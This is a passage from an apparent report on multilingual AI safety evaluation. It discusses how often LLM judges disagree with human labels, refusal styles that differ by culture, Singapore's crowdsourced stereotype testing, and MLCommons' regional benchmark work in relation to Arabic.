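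The judge's accuracy was also hard to predict. It disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili and Malay, which have far less training text than French. Evaluators therefore need the human check even for varieties that models usually handle well. The most common reason for disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

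The form of refusals also varied by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would be impolite. In Cantonese, some responses steered the user towards a legal alternative without refusing outright. A judge that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss these refusals and underestimate H. It is worth checking whether the same happens in Arabic dialects before comparing their refusal rates.

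The Cantonese results also show that equal rates can come from different decisions. Unacceptable responses were about as common in Cantonese as in English, but some prompts got an acceptable response in only one language, and this was as likely to be English as Cantonese. Most of these differences came from the content of the responses rather than from inconsistent labelling.

The exercise falls short of the protocol in other respects. The results come from one run per language, although the institutes had checked repeated runs in a few languages beforehand. Most languages had few annotators. The main results combine harmful prompts and some harmless ones in a single rate of acceptable responses, which doesn't show how safely the models handled the former or how helpfully they answered the latter. Vij and colleagues recommend repeated runs, more varied annotators and prompts adapted to each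 culture.

Singapore also organized a test in which people wrote their own prompts. According to Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, more than 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in late 2024, in English and regional languages. Such tests are good for finding problems that translated prompts miss. They are less useful for comparing languages, because different prompts will produce different results even from a model that treats every language equally.

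MLCommons matters for Arabic because SalamahBench uses its list of hazards. *Expanding AILuminate* describes testing in more languages and cultures as research in progress, and notes that most current benchmarks were built for English text. MLCommons' newer project combines text with images. By March 2026, it had more than 7,000 prompts from four places, written and checked by regional partners. MLCommons plans to cover at least six regions of East and South Asia, with translations into at least 11 regional dialects and some prompts originally written in dialect. This resembles the combined design because it uses both translated and native prompts and lets local people set local standards. But the partners it names are in Singapore, India and South Korea or belong to Google and Microsoft, and none represents an Arabic-speaking country.
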